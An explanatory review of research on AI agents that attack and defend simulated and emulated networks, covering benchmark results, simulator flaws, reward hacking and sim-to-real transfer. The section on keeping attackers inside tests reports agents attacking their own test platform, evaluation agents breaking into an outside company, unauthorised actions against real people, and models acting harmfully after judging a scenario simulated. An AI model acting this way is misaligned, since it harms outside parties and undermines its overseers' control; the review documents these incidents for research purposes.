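The Last Ones, AISI's corporate test network, has about 20 machines in four subnets, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the chain in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

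Two months later, Claude Opus 5 completed it in 8 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's findings in the system card, which Onyx Digital's *It was in the system card* quotes. AISI rated it about level with Mythos Preview and the newer Mythos 5, and with ten attempts each, the difference between six and eight could easily be chance. If each of the 32 steps were equally hard and the agent had one try at each, an 80 percent success rate would require it to get each step right

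$$0.8^{1/32} \approx 99.3\%$$

of the time. In practice the agent can retry, but it still has to keep track of what it has found over a very long attack.

Shaikh and his co-authors conclude that language models on their own are fundamentally insufficient for multi-step attacks. This conclusion fits the small models they tested, but no longer fits the most capable ones. Anthropic reports that its later model, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber evaluations. Openly available models are not far behind. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far in The Last Ones as a leading closed model from seven months earlier.

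Language models also get further in an attack when they can use more computing power. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing power used in an attack added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of this levelling off.

AISI's networks have no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty for the attacker. Experts built the 32-step chain, so completing it means finding a route they already knew. The result is strong evidence of the model's skill but does little to show that it can discover unknown attacks. AISI concluded that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly secured corporate networks once it has access to them.

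Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added defenders. Their team includes Alias Robotics, which builds the agent software in the study, and CYBER RANGES, which supplied two unpublished practice networks. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked both, first without opposition and then against language-model defenders that had full documentation and a 30-minute head start. The table shows how many machines the attacker fully controlled:

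| Network | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | Smaller model defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | 11 in 4 h 11 min | 6 in 12 h 9 min | 11 in 4 h 45 min |
| Hospital group and government agency | 16 in about 48 h, over five sessions | 0 in 6 h 53 min | 0 in 4 h 39 min |

The undefended attack on the technology company relied entirely on default or reused passwords and legitimate administrative tools, and used no software flaws. The network's owner would want to know about that route, but every method in it is familiar.

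In the defended run, the defender changed the passwords of the company's user accounts but left the default passwords on its monitoring system. The attacker signed in to that system, found records of the defender's own commands, and read one of the new passwords there. The defence had created this attack path during the attack. The technique wasn't new, since specialists know that logs can leak passwords, but the network's designers probably hadn't planned this chain of steps. An agent could find it in CyberBattleSim only if a designer had already specified that changing a password leaves a copy in the logs.

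The defenders also appeared to succeed in the other network, but with one run per combination, it is hard to say how much either defender helped. The researchers stopped the defended runs after five to seven hours, when the attacker was making no progress. Without a defender, the attacker had needed about 48 hours, and it had gained only three machines in its first session of just over four hours. Opus 4.6 did detect and block the attacker, but the smaller model put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, and the attack failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords.

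In one-hour tests on two other networks, defenders with control over every machine reduced the attacker's captures to zero. In the larger network, which had 30 machines, they did this by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable, and a company couldn't work that way. The tests would be more convincing if they had included green agents that needed the servers.

### Keeping the attacker inside the test

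A language model in an emulator has real tools, unlike an agent in CyberBattleSim, so only the barriers around the test network keep its attacks inside it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that when their attackers got stuck, some attacked the platform running the test and the defender's machine. The researchers added explicit limits to the agents' instructions and kept the attacker and defender on separate machines with separate files.

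In July 2026, OpenAI's evaluation agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) examines the incident, which implies that researchers can't assume supposedly isolated agents will stay isolated from one another or from outside systems.

AISI had an incident of its own while comparing two test networks, a comparison in which it ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to AISI's summary of its incident report, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October 2026 the institute described changes it had made to the security of its evaluations and said more work remained.

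Better-behaved models would help but can't replace the barriers. Anthropic simulated an earlier incident involving Claude Mythos 5 to test two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, though still at rates the company found concerning. They took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. But an agent that attacks freely whenever it believes it is in a test becomes dangerous if it reaches a real machine without realizing it.

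## Findings that come from flaws in the simulator

A language model that attacks an emulated network has to deal with real software, but a simulator runs on rules that people wrote, and some of those rules are wrong. An attack built on a simulator artefact earns reward only because of a bug or simplification in those rules. It can easily be mistaken for a discovery, because it scores well and appears in no catalogue of known attacks.

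### Why training finds the flaws

An agent repeats whatever raises its score, whether that is a clever attack or the result of a programming mistake in the simulator. Other kinds of automated search have the same problem. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve simulated creatures. The search often amplified a small flaw in the simulated physics until the creatures scored well by physically unrealistic means. For example, one simulator saved computation by calculating motion less precisely for creatures with fewer cells. The results surprised the researchers because they often hadn't known about the flaws, so surprise is poor evidence that an attack is real.

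Small random errors also cause trouble, because training favours the ones that help the agent. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this the simulation optimization bias. In simplified form, it is

$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat J(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta)\right] \ge 0,$$

where $J(\theta)$ is the true score of policy $\theta$ and $\hat J(\theta)$ is its estimated score in simulation. The bias is never negative, so on average the best policy in simulation looks better than it is.

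Suppose an agent can choose from ten attack routes, each truly worth 80 points, and the simulator's score for each is off by 10 points, with an equal chance of being too high or too low. All ten scores will be too low in only one case in 1,024. In every other case, the agent will pick a route that scores 90 only because of the simulator's error.

A flaw in the simulator can also hide a real attack route by making it look harder than it is. The agent then avoids the route, so it never appears in the results. This kind of error is harder to notice than a false discovery, which someone can check.

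A rule that closes one loophole can also open another. In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) added a patching action to the network of the second CAGE challenge. Each machine has a patch score between 0 and 1, the probability that an attack on it fails. Patching adds 0.3 to the score, and every attack subtracts 0.35, even if it fails. The team included this deduction partly to represent reconnaissance and partly to stop the blue agent from relying on patches all the time.

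If the defender patches a machine three times, its score is 0.9. The first attack then has a 10 percent chance of success, the second 45 percent, the third 80 percent, and the fourth 100 percent. The attacker gets in after about 2.5 attempts on average, compared with ten if the score had stayed at 0.9. If the attacker attacks and the defender patches at every step, the attacks lower the score faster than the patches raise it.

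A red agent trained under this rule would probably learn to attack well-patched machines repeatedly, and its designers might report that repeated attacks can defeat patching. On a real machine, a failed attack doesn't remove a patch. Tholl and colleagues trained only blue agents, so no red agent could learn this tactic, but the rule shows how a reasonable simplification can create an attack that works only in the simulator.

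### Reward hacking and magic observations

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without achieving what the designer wanted. It can happen even in a simulator with perfect rules, because the fault is in the score. For instance, Cody and colleagues trained an agent to smuggle data out of a network, and it could gain nearly 4 points by taking over a machine it didn't need. Such a detour only collects points, but it might look like a subtle attack path.

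Hicks and colleagues recommend simple rewards tied closely to the goal and warn against judging an agent by its average reward alone. Researchers should also measure what happened on the network, such as which machines were attacked and how often. Bates and colleagues provide some evidence for simple rewards. Their defenders with sparse rewards used costly actions sparingly, although the reward did not penalize them.

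A "magic" observation gives an agent information that no real monitoring tool could provide. Hicks and colleagues give the example of a defender that reads directly from the simulator whether a machine is compromised. They also warn that a simulator may give a defender less information than a human operator would have.

The second CAGE challenge has several examples of this. Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus* page reproduces a developer guide to the simulator, which explains that the defender's Analyse action reveals an exploited machine with certainty. The defender also sees every scan. It sees most exploits 95 percent of the time, but it always sees password guessing. Since no other exploit works on the operational server, the defender sees every successful exploit of the most valuable machine in the network.

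A red agent that trains against a defender with a perfect alarm learns that it can't take the operational server undetected, so it never finds a stealthy route that would work in a real company. When the attacker can observe things a real intruder couldn't, the simulator instead makes attacks look easier than they are. B-line, for example, starts with the full layout of the network and heads straight for a server that a real intruder would first have to find.

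### Bugs in the second CAGE challenge

In October 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Bristol released *CybORG++*, a repaired version of the second challenge's simulator. The team found faults in its actions, its rewards and its observations:

- The simulator treated the decoy for one file-transfer service as a decoy for a web server, and the defender couldn't remove another decoy at all.
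- Some exploits failed on machines where they should have worked.
- The defender was supposed to lose points for each exploited machine, but only certain exploits reliably triggered the loss.
- The defender missed far more of the intrusions on some machines than on others.

The developer guide adds that the Remove action always reported success, whether or not it had removed the intruder.

Each of these bugs could distort a search for attacks. If an exploit fails where it should work, the search misses a route. A red agent rewarded for the defender's loss has little reason to use an exploit that the scoring omits, even if the exploit opens the machine just as well. The missed intrusions are the most likely to produce a false discovery. An attacking agent would learn to prefer the machines where the defender's view was faulty, and its route through them would look like a new way to avoid detection.

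Tie-breaking rules can have a similar effect. Both sides move at once in this simulator, so it needs a rule for clashes. According to Ecosyste.ms, an exploit takes priority if the defender restores the same machine in the same step, but a restoration takes priority over an attempt to gain administrator rights. A red agent could learn to exploit a machine just as it is being restored and keep its foothold. This would look like a discovery about timing, which reinforcement learning is best placed to find, but it would depend on one entry in the simulator's priority table. Hicks and colleagues advise anyone who keeps such turn-taking to test how sensitive the trained policies are to it.

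The Turing Institute team also rebuilt the simulator from scratch as MiniCAGE, a smaller program that ran about 950 times as fast as the original with 100 simulations running in parallel on one processor. MiniCAGE can train red agents as well as blue ones, which makes it useful for finding attacks. It also simplifies the defender's choices by picking the strongest decoy for each machine.

To check that MiniCAGE behaved like the original, the team ran three simple defenders against B-line and Meander in both programs, with 500 episodes for each pair. The average scores had a correlation of 1.00, and the differences were within the standard error. This is good evidence that the two programs agree in the situations those scripts reach, but weaker evidence that they agree for a learning attacker, which may try combinations that no script uses. A correlation across six pairs also depends mostly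 on the large differences between good and bad defenders, so it could miss a small bug that only a learning attacker would exploit.

### Orders to busy agents

The fourth CAGE challenge introduced a flaw that the 2024 repair could not have caught, because every action in the second challenge takes a single step. In the fourth, restoring a machine takes five steps, removing an intruder three, and a red agent's exploit four. According to the CAGE Challenge instructions, agents must wait for one action to finish before starting another.

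Rice and colleagues published an audit of this simulator in November 2026. It covers KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders against which other researchers in the field measure their work. H-MARL Expert splits its decisions between a higher and a lower level. Both became reference defenders partly because they were available. KEEP came fifth of 14 in the challenge, and none of the four teams above it released code or a trained policy. H-MARL Expert appeared after the challenge.

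The audit first reproduced both published scores. KEEP averaged −191.34, compared with the published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34, compared with −129.53. A perfect defence would score zero, while a defender that does nothing scores about −6,593. The audit's criticism concerns what these scores measure.

If a policy sends an order to an agent that is still busy, the simulator discards the order without an error message and logs the agent as asleep for that step. The CAGE Challenge tutorial *Taking an Action* lists an "in progress" signal for actions that take several steps, but the challenge's standard observation leaves it out. The simulator's maintainers say the discarding is intended.

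The simulator deducts one point from the blue team for every Restore order, including those it discards. The challenge's published reward tables omit this penalty. If a policy orders a Restore and repeats the order on each of the next four steps, the simulator restores the machine once and the team loses five points.

Both reference defenders avoid this because their authors wrote extra code that checks whether an agent is busy. Rice and colleagues switched that check off and ran each defender through the same 100 episodes, with these results:

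| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the busy check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score without it | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Cost of switching it off | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Restore charges with the check on | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Score against a more damaging attacker | −1,115.65 | −842.76 |

For H-MARL Expert, the 145.98 points come entirely from penalties for orders that never ran. In all 100 episodes, its agents carried out the same actions with the check on and off, and nothing changed on the simulated network, but its score more than doubled in size. For KEEP, the penalties account for the whole loss to within the margin of error.

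Readers may therefore learn little about defence from a published comparison between a defender that checks and one that doesn't. The two reference defenders are 50.89 points apart with their checks on, but only 4.49 points apart with both checks off. Restore charges account for about 40 of the 50.89 points. A charge for restoring machines is reasonable because it interrupts people's work, but a reader who sees only the scores would assume that H-MARL Expert is much better at stopping intruders.

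The flaw also misled the auditors, who at first concluded that H-MARL Expert's design was harder to direct than KEEP's. They had written a supervisor, a simple rule that uses information about which machines are compromised to order a Restore. Against the more damaging attacker, it recovered 48.7 percent of KEEP's extra losses but only 14.0 percent of H-MARL Expert's. Most of this gap came from how the simulator handles busy agents. H-MARL Expert's agents were busy more often, and only 35.8 percent of the supervisor's orders to them ran, compared with 60.5 percent for KEEP. When the supervisor waited until an agent was free, it recovered 67.3 percent of the extra losses for KEEP and 58.7 percent for H-MARL Expert, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

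The same flaw may have affected another published result. Castro and colleagues found that language models defended this network badly, but they gave the models no option to sleep. In one episode, the model wrote in about a fifth of the explanations for its actions that a decoy was still being set up, yet ordered an analysis anyway. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator would have discarded any such order. This doesn't explain the whole gap between the language models and KEEP, but it makes the comparison less informative about the models' judgement.

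Red agents face the same rule, although they receive no penalty. The challenge's scripted attacker waits while it is busy, but a learned attacker or a language model that chooses an action at every step would lose three actions during each four-step exploit. Rice and colleagues did not measure this, because nobody has released such an attacker. Anyone reconstructing an attack path should still use the actions the simulator carried out, since the agent's list of choices may include steps that never happened.

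### Luck and the choice of attacker

KEEP chooses its actions at random according to probabilities, so it can play the same episode well one time and badly the next. The challenge's evaluation program fixes the random numbers that control the network but not those that control KEEP's choices. The average therefore changes from one evaluation to the next, and nobody can reproduce a published average exactly.

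To find out how much this matters, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times through each of 100 episodes. Repeated runs of the same episode had a standard deviation of 59.39 points, while the episodes themselves differed in difficulty by only 21.03. The share of the variance that came from KEEP's own sampling, including everything the attacker and users did in response, is

$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} \approx 88.9\%.$$

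The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 71.6 to 99.8 percent. It means that an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. In the audit, two sets of runs with the same policy differed by as much as 14.9 points. The top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard are 4.65 points apart, so if they vary as much as KEEP does, their order could be luck. The gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is too large to be explained by luck.

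How KEEP picks its actions also affects its score. Its average fell from −187.32 to −552.22 when it always took the most probable action. A paper that reports KEEP's score without stating how actions were selected leaves out a difference larger than most improvements in the field.

The same uncertainty affects claims about attacks. A red agent may succeed in one episode only because the defender happened to draw a poor sequence of actions. The attack may fail in the next episode, even on the same network with the same opening moves.

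Rice and colleagues wrote the more damaging attacker in the table by hand, in *Trident*'s format. It has the same actions as the standard attacker but chooses them with different probabilities. For example, after gaining ordinary access to a machine, it tries for administrator rights 90 percent of the time instead of 50. The new probabilities alone lowered KEEP's score to −316.62. When the attacker also returned to machines it controlled, the score fell to −1,115.65.

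This drop comes from a weakness in the test, since a score against the standard attacker measures defence against only one, rather unfocused opponent. H-MARL Expert still outperformed KEEP under the harsher attack, but their scores against the standard attacker did not indicate that losses could grow sixfold.

Rice and colleagues then examined five published sets of comparisons and found that none fully specified the defender versions, the handling of randomness, the scoring measure and the attacker. Missing details can change a conclusion. *ACDZero*, a 2026 paper on a new defender, reports that 71 percent of that defender's recovery actions were correct, compared with 61 percent for KEEP, but doesn't define "correct". In the audit, 45.6 percent of KEEP's Restores were correct if an intruder had to be on the machine, and 71.6 percent if an earlier alert was enough. *HC-MARL*, also from 2026,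 compares its defender with a weaker version of H-MARL that scores −181.62. The new defender's best average, −131.6, is no better than H-MARL Expert's −129.53, and the paper used seven defending agents where the standard scenario has five.

The audit covers one simulator and two defenders, and its authors don't claim that other simulators discard orders in the same way. Switching off a check that a defender learned with also differs from testing a defender that never had one. But the main flaw is a few lines of public code, so anyone can confirm it exists.

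### How to check a surprising attack

A red agent that finds something unexpected has found either a weakness in the network or a flaw in the simulator. Researchers can usually tell which by working through five steps, starting with the easiest. For example, suppose a red agent trained under Tholl and colleagues' patching rule keeps capturing a server that the defender has patched three times.

1. Replay the attack from the same starting state with the same random numbers, using the log of actions that actually ran. Then leave out one action at a time to see which ones the attack needs. Here, the attack usually fails if the agent makes only one attempt.
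2. Find the rule behind each necessary action by reading its conditions and effects in the simulator's code. In this case, it is the line that lowers the patch score after a failed attempt.
3. Change that rule and run the attack again. If failed attempts no longer lower the score, the average number of attempts rises from 2.5 to ten. It helps to train a new agent as well, because the old one may do badly just because the rules have changed.
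4. Repeat the experiment with other random seeds, the starting numbers from which a program generates its random choices. The network, the agents' choices and the training each need new ones.
5. Try the attack in an emulator, where real software determines the result.

The third step identifies the rule but doesn't settle whether the attack is an artefact, because every simulated attack depends on some rule. For example, stealing a password to open a file server also stops working if the designer changes which passwords the server accepts. The attack is an artefact if the real network doesn't follow the rule. Real servers accept stolen passwords, but they don't lose their patches when an attack fails. Someone who knows the real software has to judge whether it follows the rule.

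Retraining with a new seed can change the result a great deal. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a corrected version of its released training program. The three defenders averaged −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, so a claim based on one could easily have failed with another. A low success rate doesn't prove that an attack is an artefact, though, because a real gap in a firewall may be so hard to find that only one training run in ten discovers it. The firewall's owner would still want to close that gap. Repeated training shows how reliably an agent finds and uses a route, but the other steps are better for checking whether the route is real.

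For the last step, researchers need a way to move the agent from the simulator to an emulator. *NASimEmu* (2023) provides one by pairing a simulator based on NASim with an emulator that accepts the same actions. In a published log from the emulator, an agent scans one machine after another and finds a database service, a sign that the machine may hold sensitive data. Hicks and colleagues recommend pairing a simulator with an emulator to check the simulator's rules. If an attack works in the emulator, its steps don't depend on a bug in the simulator. If it fails, the researchers have to find out whether the simulator's rule was wrong or they set up the virtual machines differently.

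A failure of the first kind shows which rule to correct before the next round of training. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) automates this loop for simulators learned from data. A second program, the critic, looks for situations where the simulator is wrong, and the next round of learning concentrates on them. In one test, an agent had to pass through a narrow gap in a wall where the winds were complicated. The first simulator was learned from random movements and got the winds wrong. The critic located the error, and further rounds corrected it. The method needs results from the true system for comparison, so using it for a company network would first require building an emulator or collecting suitable records.

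## Whether a learned attack works on other networks and real machines

Even when an attack doesn't depend on a simulator artefact, it has only worked in the simulated network where the agent found it. It may fail on a different network, or on real machines if their software doesn't behave as the simulator's rules predict.

How much each problem matters depends on what the agent is for. A company looking for holes in its own network can build a copy and train a new agent there, so it needs an accurate copy but not an agent that can cope with unfamiliar networks. It needs both if it wants one agent to test many networks, or to imitate an intruder who has never seen the network.

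### Two parts of the gap

Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into a virtualisation gap and a modelling gap. They wrote for people who train defenders, but the division applies just as well to attackers.

The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including their machines, software, connections, ordinary users and opponents. For example, an intruder's sign-in stands out on a simulated file server that nobody else uses, but may go unnoticed among hundreds of other sign-ins on a real one.

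The modelling gap appears when somebody turns the network into a learning problem, which requires four kinds of choice:

- Time: a simulator moves in steps, while events on a real network overlap and last anywhere from a fraction of a second to hours. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, an agent treats a one-second sign-in and an hour-long search of a file server as equal delays.
- Observations: a simulator can simply report that an attack succeeded. On a real machine, a program has to work this out from a tool's output, which may be late or ambiguous.
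- Actions: "attack the web server" is a single choice in a simulator, but somebody has to translate it into commands for a real tool.
- Rewards: no real network awards 100 points for a database, so the designer has to decide what counts as success and how to detect it.

Training on a working company network would remove the virtualisation gap but not the modelling gap, because the agent would still need a step length, a list of actions and a score.

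### New addresses on the same network

In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026), Lukáš and colleagues tested one of the smallest changes a network can undergo. They took NetSecGame's data-theft scenario and changed only the IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines and subnets. The agents trained on five versions of the network, each with its own addresses, and then attacked a sixth. They had 100 steps to get the data out:

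| Agent | Wins on the new addresses |
|---|---|
| Random choice among valid actions | 6.0% |
| DQN, two versions | 2–3% |
| Double DQN with a text encoder | 0% |
| Reptile | 2.8% |
| MAML | 40.0% |
| Language model with smaller trained models | 51.6% |
| Q-learning on machine roles | 65.5% |
| Language model alone | 95.1% |

The double DQN reads its whole observation, including the addresses, as text, which a ready-made encoder turns into a vector. When the team encoded the same situations under four address ranges, the vectors formed four separate clusters, so what the agent learned in one cluster was of little use in another. This is a convincing explanation for its failure, but it is unclear how much performance the agent lost, because the paper gives its win rate on familiar networks as 100 percent in one passage and zero in another.

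The plain DQN results are harder to explain. The two versions won 25 and 35 percent of episodes when trained and tested on one network, but only 2 to 3 percent on the new addresses. These agents aren't given addresses. They choose actions using 12 numbers for each option, such as how many services the target runs and whether the agent already controls it, and new addresses alone shouldn't change those numbers. However, the agents with the low scores had trained on five networks instead of one, so the training differed as well as the test.

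Switching off random exploration for the test may also have hurt the agents' performance. Those that trained on five networks won about 35 percent of their final training episodes, when they still took some random actions. In the test they always took the action with the highest estimated value, and they spent most of their steps looking for services without attacking. An agent without random moves can get stuck like this on any network, so the DQN results are weak evidence on whether the agents memorised addresses.

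MAML and Reptile are forms of meta-learning, which trains a policy so that it can adapt to a new task with a little practice. The MAML agent played 150 practice episodes on the new network before the 350 that were scored. An owner testing a copy of a network can run that much practice, but an intruder who needed it would probably be caught. Reptile, a simpler method, did worse than random play even with practice.

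The best agent trained in NetSecGame identifies machines by description instead of address, for example as "a controlled machine with a sign-in service". It uses Q-learning to learn what to do with each kind of machine. When several machines fit the description, it usually picks one at random, so it can attack the wrong one. It needed 331,000 training episodes and several hand-written rules that removed pointless actions.

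The most successful agent was not trained in NetSecGame. It used gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI whose weights anyone can download. Its prompt contained the rules, the current state and the last ten actions. It won 250 of 263 episodes, and its wins took 28 steps on average, compared with 50 for the agent that learned machine roles. In 12 of its 13 losses, it kept proposing invalid actions until it ran out of attempts.

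A cheaper version used the same language model to analyse the situation, but smaller models trained on records of the first agent's play chose its actions. It won 51.6 percent of episodes on the new addresses and 52.2 percent on a familiar network, so renumbering barely lowered its win rate. However, it often repeated similar actions without making progress.

The ranking comes from a test with one scenario, one new set of addresses and no active defender, and the agents received different kinds of help. Agents also don't have to depend on addresses. *NASimEmu*, released in 2023, shuffles the numbers that identify machines and subnets at the start of every episode, so memorising them doesn't help.

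### Larger networks and different layouts

Real networks also differ in size and layout. In 2021, Microsoft trained a CyberBattleSim agent on a network of size 4 and tested it on one of size 10, then did the reverse. The agent did very well both times. It could choose its attack according to the software on a machine, though it could not rely on machine numbers. Because the two networks shared a structure, the agent could take a rule learned on the small one and apply it more times on the large one.

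*NASimEmu* includes a harder test with two neural network designs. The first joins the descriptions of up to 30 machines into one input and has separate weights for each position, so what it learns about the third machine doesn't carry over to the fourth. The second applies the same weights to every machine and combines the results by taking their average and maximum. It accepts any number of machines and has 4,684 parameters, compared with 77,294 for the first.

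Both designs were trained on networks with one or two subnets behind the entry point, then tested on layouts with three. In one experiment the test subnets were larger than the training subnets, and in the other they were smaller. The designs earned similar rewards on the training layouts, but the second earned more on the new layouts in both experiments. Rewards were measured per step and averaged over six training runs. A higher reward shows that the agent captured more valuable machines in the time allowed, but doesn't show that it found most of the routes.

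Even with a suitable neural network, an agent needs varied training. The StochNASim agent trained on only four networks failed on new ones. C-CyberBattleSim describes weaknesses as continuous vectors to deal with changes in the software that the machines run.

### From one simulator to another

Moving an agent to another simulator is harder because the new simulator has different observations and actions. Saika and colleagues trained agents with PPO in CyberWheel, then used them in NetSecGame and CyberBattleSim without further training.

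They first wrote a common language by hand. For each machine, a program records how far the attack has progressed, whether the agent can reach it, whether the attacker is already there and whether the machine is the target. The policy either picks a machine on which to advance the attack or does nothing. A second program translates that choice into an action the new simulator accepts. For example, if the policy picks a machine whose services are still unknown, the program for NetSecGame translates the choice into a search for services.

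Even in a common language, the typical values differ between simulators, because networks vary in size and attackers discover machines at different rates. The team therefore trained an encoder, a small neural network that turns observations from both simulators into similar vectors. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess which simulator each vector came from, and the encoder learns to fool it. The encoder minimises

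$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{fool}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rebuild}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{mean}},$$

where the $\lambda$ values are weights. The first term is small when the discriminator can't tell the simulators apart. The second is small when a decoder can rebuild the original observation from the vector, which stops the encoder from making every vector the same. The third brings the average vectors of the two simulators together. Markers that identify the attack's target bypass the encoder because they mean the same thing in both simulators. The encoder needs only observations from random play, with no rewards from the new simulator.

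The table shows the win rates. The CyberWheel figures are for the agents that moved to NetSecGame:

| Method | CyberWheel | NetSecGame | CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | – | 0.2% | 0% |
| Policy moved without translation | 21.7% | 13.5% | Not reported |
| Hand-written translation | 99.1% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Translation and learned encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% | 100% |

In NetSecGame, where the team ran three sets of 500 episodes, all the improvement came from the hand-written translation. The encoder made the agent no better there and much worse in CyberWheel. That decline is why the difference between the two simulators fell from 51.7 to 15.3 percentage points, the result Saika and colleagues emphasise.

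In CyberBattleSim, the agent captured the required eight machines in all 20 episodes with the encoder, but did almost nothing but wait and captured none without it. An agent with a true win rate of 86 percent would still win 20 episodes in a row about one time in 20. The evidence is even weaker if the episodes were nearly identical, and all of them took place on a single chain of machines.

The hand-written translation may also explain much of that result. In CyberBattleSim it supplies the specific attack, and in the early stages it ignores which machine the policy picked. A chain usually has only one sensible next step, so a policy that always chooses something other than "do nothing" might get far along it. The random player in the comparison chose from CyberBattleSim's own actions, without the translation. Testing a random player that used the translation would have shown how much the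 trained policy contributed.

### From a simulator to real software

An agent that succeeds in a second simulator isn't tied to the first one's format, but both simulators may model real machines incorrectly. Testing the agent in an emulator can show whether they do.

An agent can move from *NASimEmu*'s simulator to its emulator without changes, because both accept the same actions and return observations in the same format. When the agent chooses an exploit, the simulator changes an entry in memory, while a program in the emulator translates the action into a command for Metasploit, a widely used penetration-testing tool. Metasploit carries out the command on a virtual machine, and the program builds the agent's next observation from Metasploit's log.

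The team tested one agent on a network of ten virtual machines, including the router and the attacker's machine. Within 17 steps, the agent broke into the entry machine, scanned the subnets behind it, found a machine with sensitive data, gained administrator rights and recovered the data. Some actions failed because of unreliable connections, and some exploits failed for no obvious reason. The agent recovered by repeating them, though it had no plan for failure. A failed action left its observation unchanged, so it usually chose the same action again.

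This run shows that the simulator's actions can work together on real software, but the team followed only one attack, so the run can't show how often they do. One of *NASimEmu*'s doubtful assumptions is that an exploit will work whenever the matching service is present, although a real service may be patched or set up differently. The assumption held here because the emulator used practice machines with deliberate weaknesses. The layout was also familiar from training. After finding nothing on one machine, the agent moved to another subnet, which the team attributes to the agent having learned where sensitive data usually was.

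CybORG's developers tried a similar transfer earlier, on three machines in a line. Kunz and colleagues report that about a third of the agents' transfers from the simulator to real tools failed, a high rate for such a small network. Other researchers could not easily investigate the failures. Vyas and colleagues describe the emulator as closed source, and the *NASimEmu* team learned from CybORG's developers that work on it had stopped.

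One way to reduce such failures is to build the simulator from the emulator. CyGIL, described in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023), lets researchers train an agent in either and test it in the other. Its developers generate the simulator to match the emulator, and they report that agents trained in the simulator perform fully in the emulator. This makes the two less likely to disagree about a network that the emulator has already run, but the simulator can't supply the effects of actions that nobody has tried in the emulator.

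CyberWheel, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, also combines a simulator with an emulator. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes the simulator as a graph of machines, subnets and routers, which researchers define in a configuration file. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the simulator and emulator share a way of describing the network, but experts have to specify the network, detectors and rewards in detail. Hicks and colleagues praise CyberWheel for basing the defender's observations on existing detection tools. None of these sources gives a success rate for agents moved from the simulator to the emulator.

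According to a report that Hicks and colleagues cite, Britain's ARCD programme had some success in moving a defender from the PrimAITE simulator to the PalisAIDE range, but the move took a lot of engineering.

### A similarity score without a win rate

Saika and colleagues' abstract reports that transferred policies behaved much like native ones in "emulated virtual-machine environments", with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.085. This number compares how often two agents use each type of action. If $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the shares of action type $a$, and $m_a$ is the average of the two, the divergence is

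$$\text{JS} = \tfrac12 \sum_a p_a \log\frac{p_a}{m_a} + \tfrac12 \sum_a q_a \log\frac{q_a}{m_a}.$$

Researchers ran a reference policy on NASim's emulator and compared its mix of five action types with those of policies translated from NetSecGame and CyberWheel. They measured the difference as a divergence, which is zero when two agents use the same mix. The translated NetSecGame policy had a divergence of 0.085. Translation lowered the CyberWheel policy's divergence from 0.111 to 0.087.

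The paper gives no win rate for transferred policies on the emulator and leaves full emulation results to future work. A similar mix of actions is weak evidence that a transferred policy succeeds, because the measure ignores the actions' order and targets. An agent that ran all its exploits before its scans would score zero, a perfect match, against one that scanned first, although only the second could use the scan results to guide its exploits. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a transferred attack works on real software.

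### A larger test, with defenders

The most thorough test of simulator-trained agents on real software used defending agents. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) tested them on a network of 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An automated tool called Lore attacked the network for two hours at a time while simulated employees sent emails and opened files. Lore either kept to the fastest path to a payroll server (the guided setting) or chose machines more randomly (the exploratory setting).

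The defenders could shut machines down or block their traffic to other subnets. Each defender lost points both for machines that Lore captured and for services that it switched off itself. The table shows the average scores with employees present, where zero would be perfect:

| Defender | Guided attack | Exploratory attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2,883 | −10,875 |
| Fixed rule that responds to every alert | −9,525 | −12,157 |
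| Learned policy | −13,205 | −14,270 |
| Learned policy, trained with false and missed alerts | −5,812 | −8,597 |
| Human operators | −2,956 | −2,875 |

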